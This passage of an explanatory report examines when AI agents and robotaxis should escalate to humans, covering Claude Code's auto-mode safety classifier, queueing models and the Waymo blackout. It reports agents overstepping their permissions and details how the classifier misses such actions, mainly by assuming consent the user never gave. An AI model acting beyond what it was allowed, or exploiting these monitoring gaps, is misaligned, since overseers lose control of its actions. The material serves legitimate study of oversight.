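The remaining trigger is the agent's own request. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how often Claude Code stops to ask for clarification. The data covered 500,000 interactive sessions, according to MarketNews. Claude Code asked more often as tasks became more complex. On the most complex goals, it asked in 16.4 percent of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1 percent, according to the software company Cosmic.

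Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that 35 percent of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21 percent to gather diagnostic information and 13 percent to clarify a vague request. So at least 69 percent of the stops were mainly about getting the task right, which suggests that stopping is not the meaningful safety property the paper calls it. Such stops are useful, and clarifying a request can prevent harm, but they don't show that the agent asks before doing something dangerous.

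Data on how often people intervene or agents escalate are hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's text as republished by The Greek Courier. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites data from Baumann and colleagues in which agents escalated 1 to 3 percent of the time, and assumes that more capable agents escalate less. That may be true, but agents that fail to notice problems also escalate less. To tell the two apart, someone would have to check a sample of the actions the agent took without asking.

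### How Claude Code's automated check works

Since agents don't reliably ask, many policies add a separate check. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it divided actions into three groups. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading files, go ahead, as do actions the user has specifically permitted. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, a language model.

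The classifier first runs a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model processes the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
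|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets more harmful actions through. Under the cost rule, this makes sense if a needless block does a lot of damage compared with a harmful action, or if harmful actions are very rare. The 17 percent rate represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

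In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the instructions, but the changes did more harm than good. *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may approve risky actions when it has too little information about the user's systems.

Later tests gave lower miss rates, including the 11 percent in the study with 1,053 testers. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with artificial cases, and after Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate across these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. On attacks that Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old one caught. These figures don't replace the 17 percent, because only the 52 earlier cases were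 real mistakes by agents, and invented dangers may be easier to recognise.

The classifier gives the agent a reason for each block, so a needless block usually leads to little more than a retry. B is then probably smaller than c, and blocking is better than asking. The program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, because by then another retry is unlikely to help. At an error rate of 0.4 percent, twenty needless blocks would take about 5,000 checked actions on average, so reaching twenty much sooner suggests that something is wrong. The agent may be pursuing something harmful, or the task may require a step that the check blocks. A person can tell which. If no user is present, the program stops.

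Some requests go to a person whatever the classifier decides. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists these requests, which include deleting critical folders and using any tool the user has marked as always requiring approval. These fixed rules don't rely on the classifier being right, though they can't account for context.

### Should a machine review actions first?

One reason to let software review actions first is that it leaves fewer for a person to review. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 actions reaching the classifier is harmful and that the error rates from March apply. Of 100,000 actions, the classifier blocks 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. A person who reviews only the blocked actions sees about 483 instead of 100,000, and about one in six is harmful. She should also judge these more accurately than she would an unfiltered stream,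 because harmful actions are no longer rare among them.

But a person in this position can't make the check safer, because she sees only actions that it has already stopped. She can release the harmless ones, but she may also release some harmful ones. If she catches 80 percent of the harmful actions she reviews, she lets about 17 go ahead, in addition to the 17 the check missed. With L at 50 and c at 1, reviewing the blocked actions costs about 1,300 in total, including the harm she lets through. Leaving them blocked costs 4,000 if each needless block costs 10, but only 400 if it costs 1. Human review is therefore worthwhile only when the agent has no other way to do the job.

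Someone would have to review actions that the check allowed to catch the harmful ones it missed. The most promising to review are those that the fast filter flagged and the second stage cleared. In this example, only about ten of these roughly 8,100 actions are harmful. Reviewing them all would be worthwhile only if each harmful action cost around 1,000, so improving the check makes more sense for most work.

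Software also doesn't tire. In Anthropic's study, the check did as well in long sessions as in short ones, unlike the testers. But when people are interrupted less often, they know less about what the agents have been doing when a handoff comes. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

A more serious risk is that the agent and the check make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly accepts one harmful action in ten. If their errors are independent, one in a hundred gets past both, but if they always err on the same actions, one in ten does, the same as with no check. An agent that attempts a harmful action by mistake has already judged it acceptable, and a check built on a similar model may well accept it too. In Claude Code, both models come from Anthropic.

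Anthropic reduces this risk by showing the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain malicious instructions. The classifier did worse on real overreaching actions when it received this material. Without it, though, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it guessed.

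Withholding the explanations removes one source of shared error but not the similarities that come from training. The classifier's most common mistake was to assume consent that the user hadn't given, and an overreaching agent presumably makes the same mistake. This is consistent with shared errors but doesn't prove them, because such cases may be difficult for any reviewer. Running another company's model on the same 52 actions would help settle this. If it missed mostly different ones, a second check would be worthwhile.

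A check also has to be able to stop an action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record an objection while the work continues, from an effective gate, which changes what happens next. Claude Code's classifier acts as both. It can refuse to let an agent delegate part of a task to another agent, but when it reviews the second agent's work afterward, it can only attach a warning to the results. The first agent then has to decide whether to take the warning seriously, and it may have the same blind spots as the second.

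Jarmak's advice to widen an agent's authority one class of action at a time fits the cost rule well, because p, L and B all differ between classes. Evidence that an agent edits test files safely is no reason to let it change a production database. A company could begin by sending every action in a class to a human and having a second person recheck a sample, including some that the first reviewer approved. Once it knows roughly how often such actions are harmful and how many of the harmful ones its reviewers catch, it can decide whether the class still needs human review.

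## When an agent should ask, and whose question comes first

An escalation policy that sends the right decisions to a person can still waste her time if a question arrives too late to be useful or delays a more important one from another agent. Many of these questions involve no danger. The agent lacks a fact, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept, and might be able to find it without help.

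### Asking someone who may not reply

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by Eric Horvitz (1999), treats asking the user as an option between acting and doing nothing. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Each option had one value if the user wanted the meeting and another if not, and the program chose the option with the highest expected value.

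| Option (invented values) | User wants a meeting | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |

With these values, the program should do nothing if the chance is below 33 percent, ask if it is between 33 and 78 percent, and act if it is higher. If the user is busy and a needless question is worth only 0.5, the range for asking shrinks to between 45 and 71 percent. LookOut also delayed its offers until the user had probably finished reading the message, and withdrew a question if the user did not reply.

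A scheduling assistant can drop an unanswered question, but other agents need someone to decide. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, learned this from Electric Elves, a system whose software agents managed their research group's meetings. At first, an agent that had handed a decision to its user waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided alone, and one agent then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

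Their solution was to plan the whole sequence in advance. The plan H(5)A, for example, means that the agent asks the human, waits up to five minutes, and then decides for itself. A plan can also include a step that buys time, such as postponing the meeting once by 15 minutes. To compare plans, the agent needs estimates of how good each party's decision would be, how likely the human is to reply at each moment, what waiting costs, and what buying time costs. If the quality of the decisions stays the same and waiting becomes steadily more expensive, their formula implies that the agent should keep waiting as long as:

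*chance of a reply in the next minute × advantage of the human's decision > cost of waiting another minute*

A fixed five-minute limit on waiting doesn't account for how much harm the delay does. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the human replies in the next minute, and the human's decision would be worth 4 more than the agent's. Waiting that minute is then worth 0.4 on average. An hour before the meeting, the delay does almost no harm, so the agent should wait. Once six people are sitting in the room, each minute of delay probably does more than 0.4 of harm, so the agent should decide or postpone.

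*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using such plans for today's AI agents. The estimates would then also need to cover whether an action is reversible and what the agent is allowed to do.

### Ranking robots by their need for help

With several agents, the supervisor also has to choose whom to help. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) studied a simplified version of this problem, in which everyone knows in advance how long each robot's tasks take with and without help. Even then, finding the schedule that finishes all the work soonest is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. An exact solver needed about 8 seconds for two robots with eight tasks each, and almost five minutes for three robots with fifteen. The researchers therefore developed a faster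 approximate method, which assigns help to the robot due to finish last and then looks for helped tasks that block a better schedule.

Operators of real fleets rarely know when a robot will get stuck. One alternative to a full schedule is to give each robot a score and send a free human to the robot with the highest score. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) does this, and also sets a minimum time for each visit so that people don't keep switching between robots. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if someone is free.

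*Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) scores each robot using the Whittle index. If a robot were charged a fee for every period in which it received help, its index would be the fee at which getting help and working alone were equally good. The index depends only on that robot's own situation, so a computer can calculate it for each robot separately, and adding a robot doesn't change the others' scores.

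In simulations with up to four robots and two human operators, this index method came within about 13 percent of the best possible allocation. With more robots, the researchers could not compute the best allocation, but the method did better than the simpler rules they tried. The worst of these rules sent people only to robots that were already stuck, so a fleet that calls a human only after a breakdown may do better to ask a little earlier.

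### Searching, working or asking

Unlike a robot stuck in a pothole, which usually can't free itself, an AI agent that lacks a fact may find it in old emails or project records. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, built a mathematical model of the choice between searching for the fact and asking a person. In their running example, a manager has several agents, each handling one purchase and missing a requirement.

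In each period, an agent can either search its records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. Sending a question takes the agent no time, so it can keep working or searching while it waits, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The human is available in any period with probability *a* and answers at most one question. The model assigns a penalty of *w* to each period a task remains unfinished, *c* to each search, *κ* to each question for the interruption, and *η* to each answer for the human's time. One central program makes all the decisions, including which question the human answers.

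Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. If *p* is the initial chance that they do, and *α* is the chance that one search finds an answer that is there, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability:

*q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)*

With *p* at 0.6 and *α* at 0.5, the first search has a 30 percent chance of success, the second 21 percent and the sixth about 2 percent. An agent that has finished its other work and already asked, but finds the human away, should keep searching as long as *q(k)(η + w/a)* exceeds *c*, because a successful search spares the human from answering and saves the agent an average wait of 1/*a* periods. If *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the agent should stop after five failures.

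How many searches the agent should make before asking depends on *κ*, the penalty for interrupting. In the same example, it should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5 or less, and only after three failed searches if *κ* is 8.

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can lead an agent to ask sooner, even though it could do that work first. In their example, *w*, *κ* and *η* are all 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is available half the time. The records contain the answer half the time, and one search is enough to find out whether they do. The table gives the average results of each strategy.

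| Other work | Strategy | Periods to finish | Searches | Questions sent | Answers needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Search first, ask if that fails | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.10 |
| None | Ask first, search if the human is away | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| One period | Search first, ask if that fails | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.60 |
| One period | Ask first, search if the human is away | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.55 |
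| One period | Ask first, never search | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |

Searching before asking is better when the agent has no other work. If it has one period of other work, it does better to ask first, because a prompt answer arrives while it is doing that work, whereas a search would delay the work.

The last row shows why the option to withdraw a question matters. If an agent had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4.00 and searching first 3.60, so it should search first. If the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question, asking first is the best strategy, with a total cost of 3.55. However, the agent then sends twice as many questions on average, and the chance that the human has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent.

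Wang and colleagues conclude that people should not judge agents only by how rarely they ask. The mathematics supports this, but in the example a saving of 0.05 requires 50% more answers from the supervisor. If the cost per answer were above 1.2 instead of 1, the agent should go back to searching first. The advice therefore depends heavily on this cost, which is hard to measure and which approval fatigue would raise.

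### When a third task reverses the order

The same paper shows that no score calculated for each task separately can always put the questions in the right order. In its example, the human is always available and answers one question per period. The agents have no other work, a single search settles whether the records contain the answer, and the fees are small (0.01 for a search and 0.05 each for a question and an answer).

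- Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer itself.
- Task B costs 1 per period, and its agent has a 10 percent chance.
- Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the human knows the answer.

Suppose at first that there are only A and B. While the human answers one agent's question, the other agent searches. If she answers A first, B has a 90 percent chance of still needing her, so the expected loss from the delay is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If she answers B first, A has a 25 percent chance of still needing her, so the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 = 1.00. She should therefore answer A first, although the difference is small.

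If there is also a task C, it has to wait at least one period whether A or B goes first. It waits another period if the second task also needs the human, which happens 90 percent of the time if A goes first and 25 percent of the time if B does.

| | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay to the other task | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Further delay to C | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| Total cost with A and B only | 6.10 | 6.135 |
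| Total cost with A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With C in the queue, the human should answer B first. Answering C first would be worse, with a loss of 7.86. Nothing about A or B has changed, so a score that ranks A ahead of B without C must also do so with C, where that order is wrong. The most urgent question can wait if its agent will probably find the answer on its own, because the human is then free sooner to help agents that can't proceed without her.

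An index can still be a good approximation. In the two-task case, choosing wrongly would have raised the cost by less than 1 percent.

### The price of sharing a person

A program could in principle account for the whole queue by working through every possible sequence of events, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore look at tasks two at a time. For each pair, they calculate the lowest expected cost if the two tasks share one human, then subtract what the two would cost if each had its own human. They call the difference the pairwise price of shared attention.

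In the example above, A would cost 4.10 and B would cost 1.10 if each had its own human, for a total of 5.20. When they share a human they cost 6.10, so sharing adds 0.90.

The price is easiest to calculate when neither agent has other work or any hope of finding the answer. The human should then answer the more urgent question first, and the less urgent task waits an extra 1/*a* periods on average:

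*price = smaller delay weight / a*

If the human is available half the time and the tasks have delay weights of 4 and 1, the price is 1/0.5 = 2.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates the future cost of a group of tasks by adding the cost of each task alone and the extra cost of each pair. In each period, it picks the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost, then recalculates after seeing what happened. It gets the three-task example right because at most two tasks still need an answer after the first one is given, and the estimate is exact for two tasks.

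The prices generally make agents search more and ask less than they would under a policy that ignores sharing. A successful search helps the agent that made it and shortens the queue for the others. Once searching can no longer help, the policy's cost is never more than twice the minimum, even with many tasks.

### How well the policy worked

The researchers compared the policy with the true optimum on 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks.

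| Policy | Average excess over the lowest possible cost | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method without the pairwise prices | 1.24% | 21% |
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 31% | 236% |
| Search once, then ask | 43% | 138% |
| Always ask, in random order | 59% | 331% |

The pairwise policy saved between 18 and 31 percent on average compared with the three simple rules at the bottom of the table. Most of this saving comes from weighing searching against asking for each task. The version without prices does this too, and that alone brings it close to the optimum. Adding the prices saved another 1.1 percent on average.

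The prices help more when there are more tasks. In separate simulations, using them saved 2.3 percent with four tasks and 12.1 percent with 48. A developer with three or four agents would therefore gain little from them, but someone responsible for dozens might gain a lot.

These simulations follow the model's own assumptions, so they show that the policy solves the model well but don't test whether the model describes a real workplace. The policy was also given the true probabilities. When the human's availability was understated by 0.2, the policy's average excess rose to 0.74 percent and its largest to about 10 percent. The version without prices did better under the same error, with an average excess of 0.53 percent.

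A smaller trial used real language-model agents. Each had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest one that could deliver within a time limit the agent hadn't been told. A script played the human. The trial ran ten groups of four tasks in each of four settings. When the human was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the pairwise policy cost 11.2 percent less on average than the version without prices. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches and sent 3 questions per group, while the other version never searched and sent 4 questions.

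The saving varied so much between groups (a standard deviation of 27 percentage points) that ten groups are too few to rule out an average saving of zero. But the observed average is close to the 9.4 percent the model predicts, which makes chance a less likely explanation. When a human was always available and searches were expensive, the two versions cost exactly the same. The agents read every document correctly and made the right choice every time, so the trial provides little evidence about agents that misunderstand what they find.

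### What the model leaves out

In the model, the human's answers and any search results are always correct. Her availability and accuracy stay constant however many questions she has answered, and the fixed fees *κ* and *η* don't account for her fatigue. Because reviewers often approve dangerous actions, the policy is better suited to questions about missing facts than to requests for permission.

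An agent in the model never acts on a guess either, though guessing is often sensible when mistakes are easy to fix. If a guess is right 80 percent of the time and correcting a wrong one costs 2, guessing costs 0.4 on average, assuming somebody notices the mistake. One question and its answer cost 2 in the earlier example. The ban on guessing therefore makes sense for irreversible work but probably leads to too many questions when the work is reversible.

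In the model, the human answers one question at a time and is no more likely to be available just after answering than at any other moment. Real supervisors often answer several questions in one sitting. *Calm Agent* (2026) points out that grouping requests reduces interruptions but can delay an urgent decision, and that highlighting one task makes the others easier to overlook.

A simpler way to protect a person's attention is to limit the number of questions per task. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested limits of one to three questions with eight language models, mostly on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Their measure of burden adds 1 point for each question, up to 1 more if it is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it was not worth asking. When people compared conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more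 effort matched this measure 75 percent of the time.

The limits reduced the burden by 36 to 73 percent, and the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the task score they achieved without limits. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the burden by another 13 percent. Mandatory confirmations didn't count toward the limit, which matters if the same agent also asks permission for risky actions.

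Unlike a price, a limit of three questions stays the same whether the supervisor has one agent or forty, and it blocks a fourth question even if that is the one that matters. But a limit is easier to apply because nobody needs to estimate probabilities.

### When in a task an answer helps most

These models penalize delay but assume that an answer is as useful late in a task as early on. That is reasonable if the agent pauses or does only work that the answer can't affect. If it continues with a wrong assumption, it may have to start again when the answer arrives.

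In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers lose their value. They gave agents 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it at five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the number of steps an agent needs with full instructions. The agents couldn't ask for the information. Across more than 6,000 runs, they recorded how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows some of the results.

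| Task and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tool-use tasks, goal | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Short tool-use tasks, input data | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Code repair, goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Code repair, input data | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

In the short tool-use tasks, learning the goal helped a great deal when the agent was 10 percent of the way through, but hardly at all by the halfway point. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. In code repair, even an answer 90 percent of the way through was clearly better than none. According to the paper's summary, any clarification after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never asking, but the code-repair results contradict this.

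Each row combines only 18 to 28 task-model pairs, so small differences mean little. In the last row, agents did better when they got the information at 10 percent than when they had it from the start, which is probably chance. In a third set of tasks, simulated office work, the agents failed so often that timing made little visible difference. Three of the models, all since superseded, were free to ask in that setting. Two waited until about halfway through on average, and the third never asked.

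These results suggest a rule, missing from the pairwise policy, for ordering questions. If two agents are still working, a person should usually answer a question about the goal from one that has just started before a question about input data from one that is halfway through. If both have paused, neither answer is losing value in this way, so the order should depend on the ordinary harm from delay.

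*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared making an agent finish its questions before writing any code with letting it switch freely between asking and coding. The 100 tasks were based on real software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, and a language model played the client.

| Model | Tasks passed, questions first | Tasks passed, questions throughout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 26% |
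| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 13% |

Letting the agents keep asking questions made them perform much worse. They also understood the requirements less well at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that agents confuse assumptions they have dropped with what the client actually wants. The experiment used two of the weaker models the researchers tested, and stronger ones may do better.

This differs from the advice to ask and keep working because, in the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent always knows which work the answer can't affect, and the agents in the Upwork tasks evidently didn't. An agent that can't tell should get its main questions answered before it starts. Clients could often answer them by then. In the conversations behind these jobs, 69 percent of the requirements missing from the original request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. For the remaining questions, Li and colleagues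 recommend that the agent update its list of requirements, plan and tests whenever an answer changes an assumption.

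## What agents do while they wait, and when many ask at once

Even a well-timed question can go unanswered for a while because the supervisor is asleep, away or busy with another agent. The agent needs a rule for what to do while it waits.

### Options for an unanswered request

The simplest option is to stop and wait. An agent can also carry on with reversible work that doesn't depend on the answer. For example, a coding agent that has asked whether it may delete an old database can write tests in a separate copy of the project.

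If no one answers within a time limit, the agent can default to the action that would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong. The coding agent would keep the database, and a robotaxi that doesn't understand a junction might take another route. A default is dangerous if it treats silence as consent. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, a participant with the most automated drones in effect approved an attack by being busy elsewhere for half a minute.

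The request can also go to another person. If one of Waymo's centres has an outage, Waymo automatically moves the work to another centre. Rerouting helps when one person or office is unavailable, but not when everyone is busy. The operator can also stop the whole fleet, which makes sense if the same problem is affecting many agents.

An escalation policy can combine these options. The coding agent might ask its developer, do other work for an hour, then ask a colleague, and leave the database alone if nobody has replied by evening. It should also check the database again before acting on a late answer, because someone may have started using it since the agent asked.

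### What makes a hold safe

A hold is safe if waiting harms nobody, the agent can wait as long as an answer might take, and it can resume without creating a new danger. A hold before a command starts usually meets all three conditions. A hold halfway through a database change may not, because the unfinished change can lock out other users or leave the records inconsistent. The agent should therefore ask before the first step it can't safely interrupt.

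For vehicles, the nearest equivalent is the minimal risk condition. When driving software can no longer cope, regulations require it to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should bring the car to a stop. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this stop is only the least risky state available at that moment and may not be safe. A car with a failing power supply may have to stop in a motorway lane, where traffic approaches at high speed. The hard shoulder is usually safer, and stopping on a city street is less dangerous because traffic is slower.

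*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a car that stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends up somewhere safe. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants the definition to include a minimum standard. He says a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3 of the industry's automation scale, which requires a person ready to take over, rather than level 4, which does not.

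Leaving a minimal risk condition can also be dangerous. Kröger and Brettin describe a remote operator who tries to move a damaged car from a motorway lane to the shoulder. If the connection fails on the way, the car may stop somewhere worse. Waymo has a tool for similar situations that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, the company had used it only in training. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive where it could not stop at an acceptable risk.

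The analysis is based on brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants and covers privately owned cars, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. Two of its points matter even more for fleets. The first is that a shoulder with room for one car may not have room for several. The second is that an international standard requires human involvement before a car resumes its journey, so if a fault stops hundreds of cars, people must be involved in restarting each one.

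Companies plan for a missing answer in different ways. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional, also replying to Senator Markey, wrote that its car stays in a minimal risk condition if remote staff can't solve the problem, and that the company may send someone to the car. Neither reply gives a time limit.

Some agents can't wait indefinitely. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

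Many agents stopping at once can cause harm, even if each stop might be reasonable on its own. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops, and that minor collisions followed. Police told Reuters that passengers got out safely and nobody was injured, but some were stuck for up to two hours, according to *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026). A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles nationwide.

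### The San Francisco blackout

The Wuhan stoppage began with a fault in the fleet. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the cars' software was working as designed, but too many cars sent requests for help at once.

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a remote assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. They had worked well enough in smaller outages.

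The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited at the junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

The cars normally resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers, but they were designed to wait for a person at these junctions. They usually pull over when they lose contact with the assistants, but apparently didn't when the connection worked and the answer was slow.

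Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition, which requires that a car stand for at least two minutes and be unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, including ordinary traffic, and that it can't always tell whether the help was necessary. After a city hearing on 2 March 2026, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that was the number of stops, not cars. The SFCTA also reported that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

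*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives more detail from the city's emergency services. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car out of other crews' way. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and a third blocked a fire engine on its way to a different fire. Immobilised cars also held up public transport in seven reported incidents, once for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because staff were too busy to record everything.

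Emergency dispatchers waited in a separate queue. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent 156 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. One person reserved for the city's dispatchers could probably have answered most of the calls immediately, because the total time was so small.

Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and apparently not a software failure. He said Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

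The timeline largely supports him. The surge came almost four hours after the power failed, and Waymo took nearly another hour to suspend service. The company had already begun returning some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. But the confirmation rule was part of the cars' design, so management wasn't the only cause of the failure. Suspending service also didn't clear the streets immediately, since the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m.

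Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the confirmations they need. At the hearing, the company apologised and described a new system for deciding which problems to deal with first. It declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had per car, or when it would be able to respond faster.

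California has since tightened its rules. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars to leave a closed area within two minutes of an order from local emergency officials. The two-minute limit covers only the company's instruction, so clearing the street can take longer if cars are stuck in traffic.

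### How a queue builds up

Suppose 1,000 agents run into the same fault within five minutes, and 70 people each answer one request a minute. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026, but the other numbers are invented.

In five minutes the staff can answer at most 5 × 70 = 350 requests, which leaves at least 650 agents waiting. Even if no more requests arrive, clearing these takes another 650/70 = 9.3 minutes. If the requests arrive at a steady rate and people answer them in order, an agent waits 4.6 minutes on average before someone turns to its request, and the last agent waits 9.3 minutes.

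Average workload hides this problem. Over an hour, the 70 people could answer 4,200 requests, so 1,000 requests would take only 24 percent of their time. The staff would seem more than large enough, even though hundreds of cars had blocked junctions for several minutes because the requests came in a surge.

In practice, staff also have ordinary requests to answer. If these take up 40 percent of their time, the backlog reaches 790 requests after five minutes and takes another 19 minutes to clear. The average workload for that hour is 64 percent, below the 70 percent limit used in estimates of fan-out.

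Waiting cars can also create new requests. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in San Francisco, and suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral. Suppose 650 cars are waiting and each minute one in ten blocks another car, which then asks for help. That adds 65 requests a minute at first, nearly as many as the staff can answer, so clearing the queue takes 26 minutes instead of 9. With more than 700 cars waiting, the queue would keep growing even if the original fault had disappeared. It could make sense to answer the car at the front of a jam first, even if others have waited longer.

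Surges also change the effect of a time limit. If each of the 1,000 agents withdraws its request after two minutes and follows its default, the staff answer 490 requests and the other 510 agents follow their defaults. A default that the designer expected agents to use once a week would then apply in most cases during an emergency. It has to be safe when hundreds of agents follow it at once, and pulling over may be unsafe if they all need the same kerb.

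### Reducing the backlog

In the hypothetical example, an operator could keep every wait to two minutes in any of four ways, but each brings a new risk.

| Remedy | What it would take | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Give one answer to identical requests | One decision for the whole group | One mistake reaches every agent |
| Relax confirmation rules in advance | 51% fewer requests | Agents act in cases where a person would have stopped them |
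| Keep staff in reserve | 143 people instead of 70 | Reserve staff get bored and lose practice |
| Limit fleet activity | At most 490 agents exposed to the fault | People lose the service, and parked agents take up space |

Answering identical requests together saves the most time. If people wrongly approve 2 percent of requests, answering 1,000 agents separately produces about 20 errors, while a single shared answer has a 2 percent chance of producing 1,000. The expected number of errors is the same, but 1,000 errors at once could do far more harm than 20 spread out. But several people can spend a few minutes on one shared decision, and if this lowers the chance of error to 0.2 percent, the expected number of errors falls from 20 to 2.

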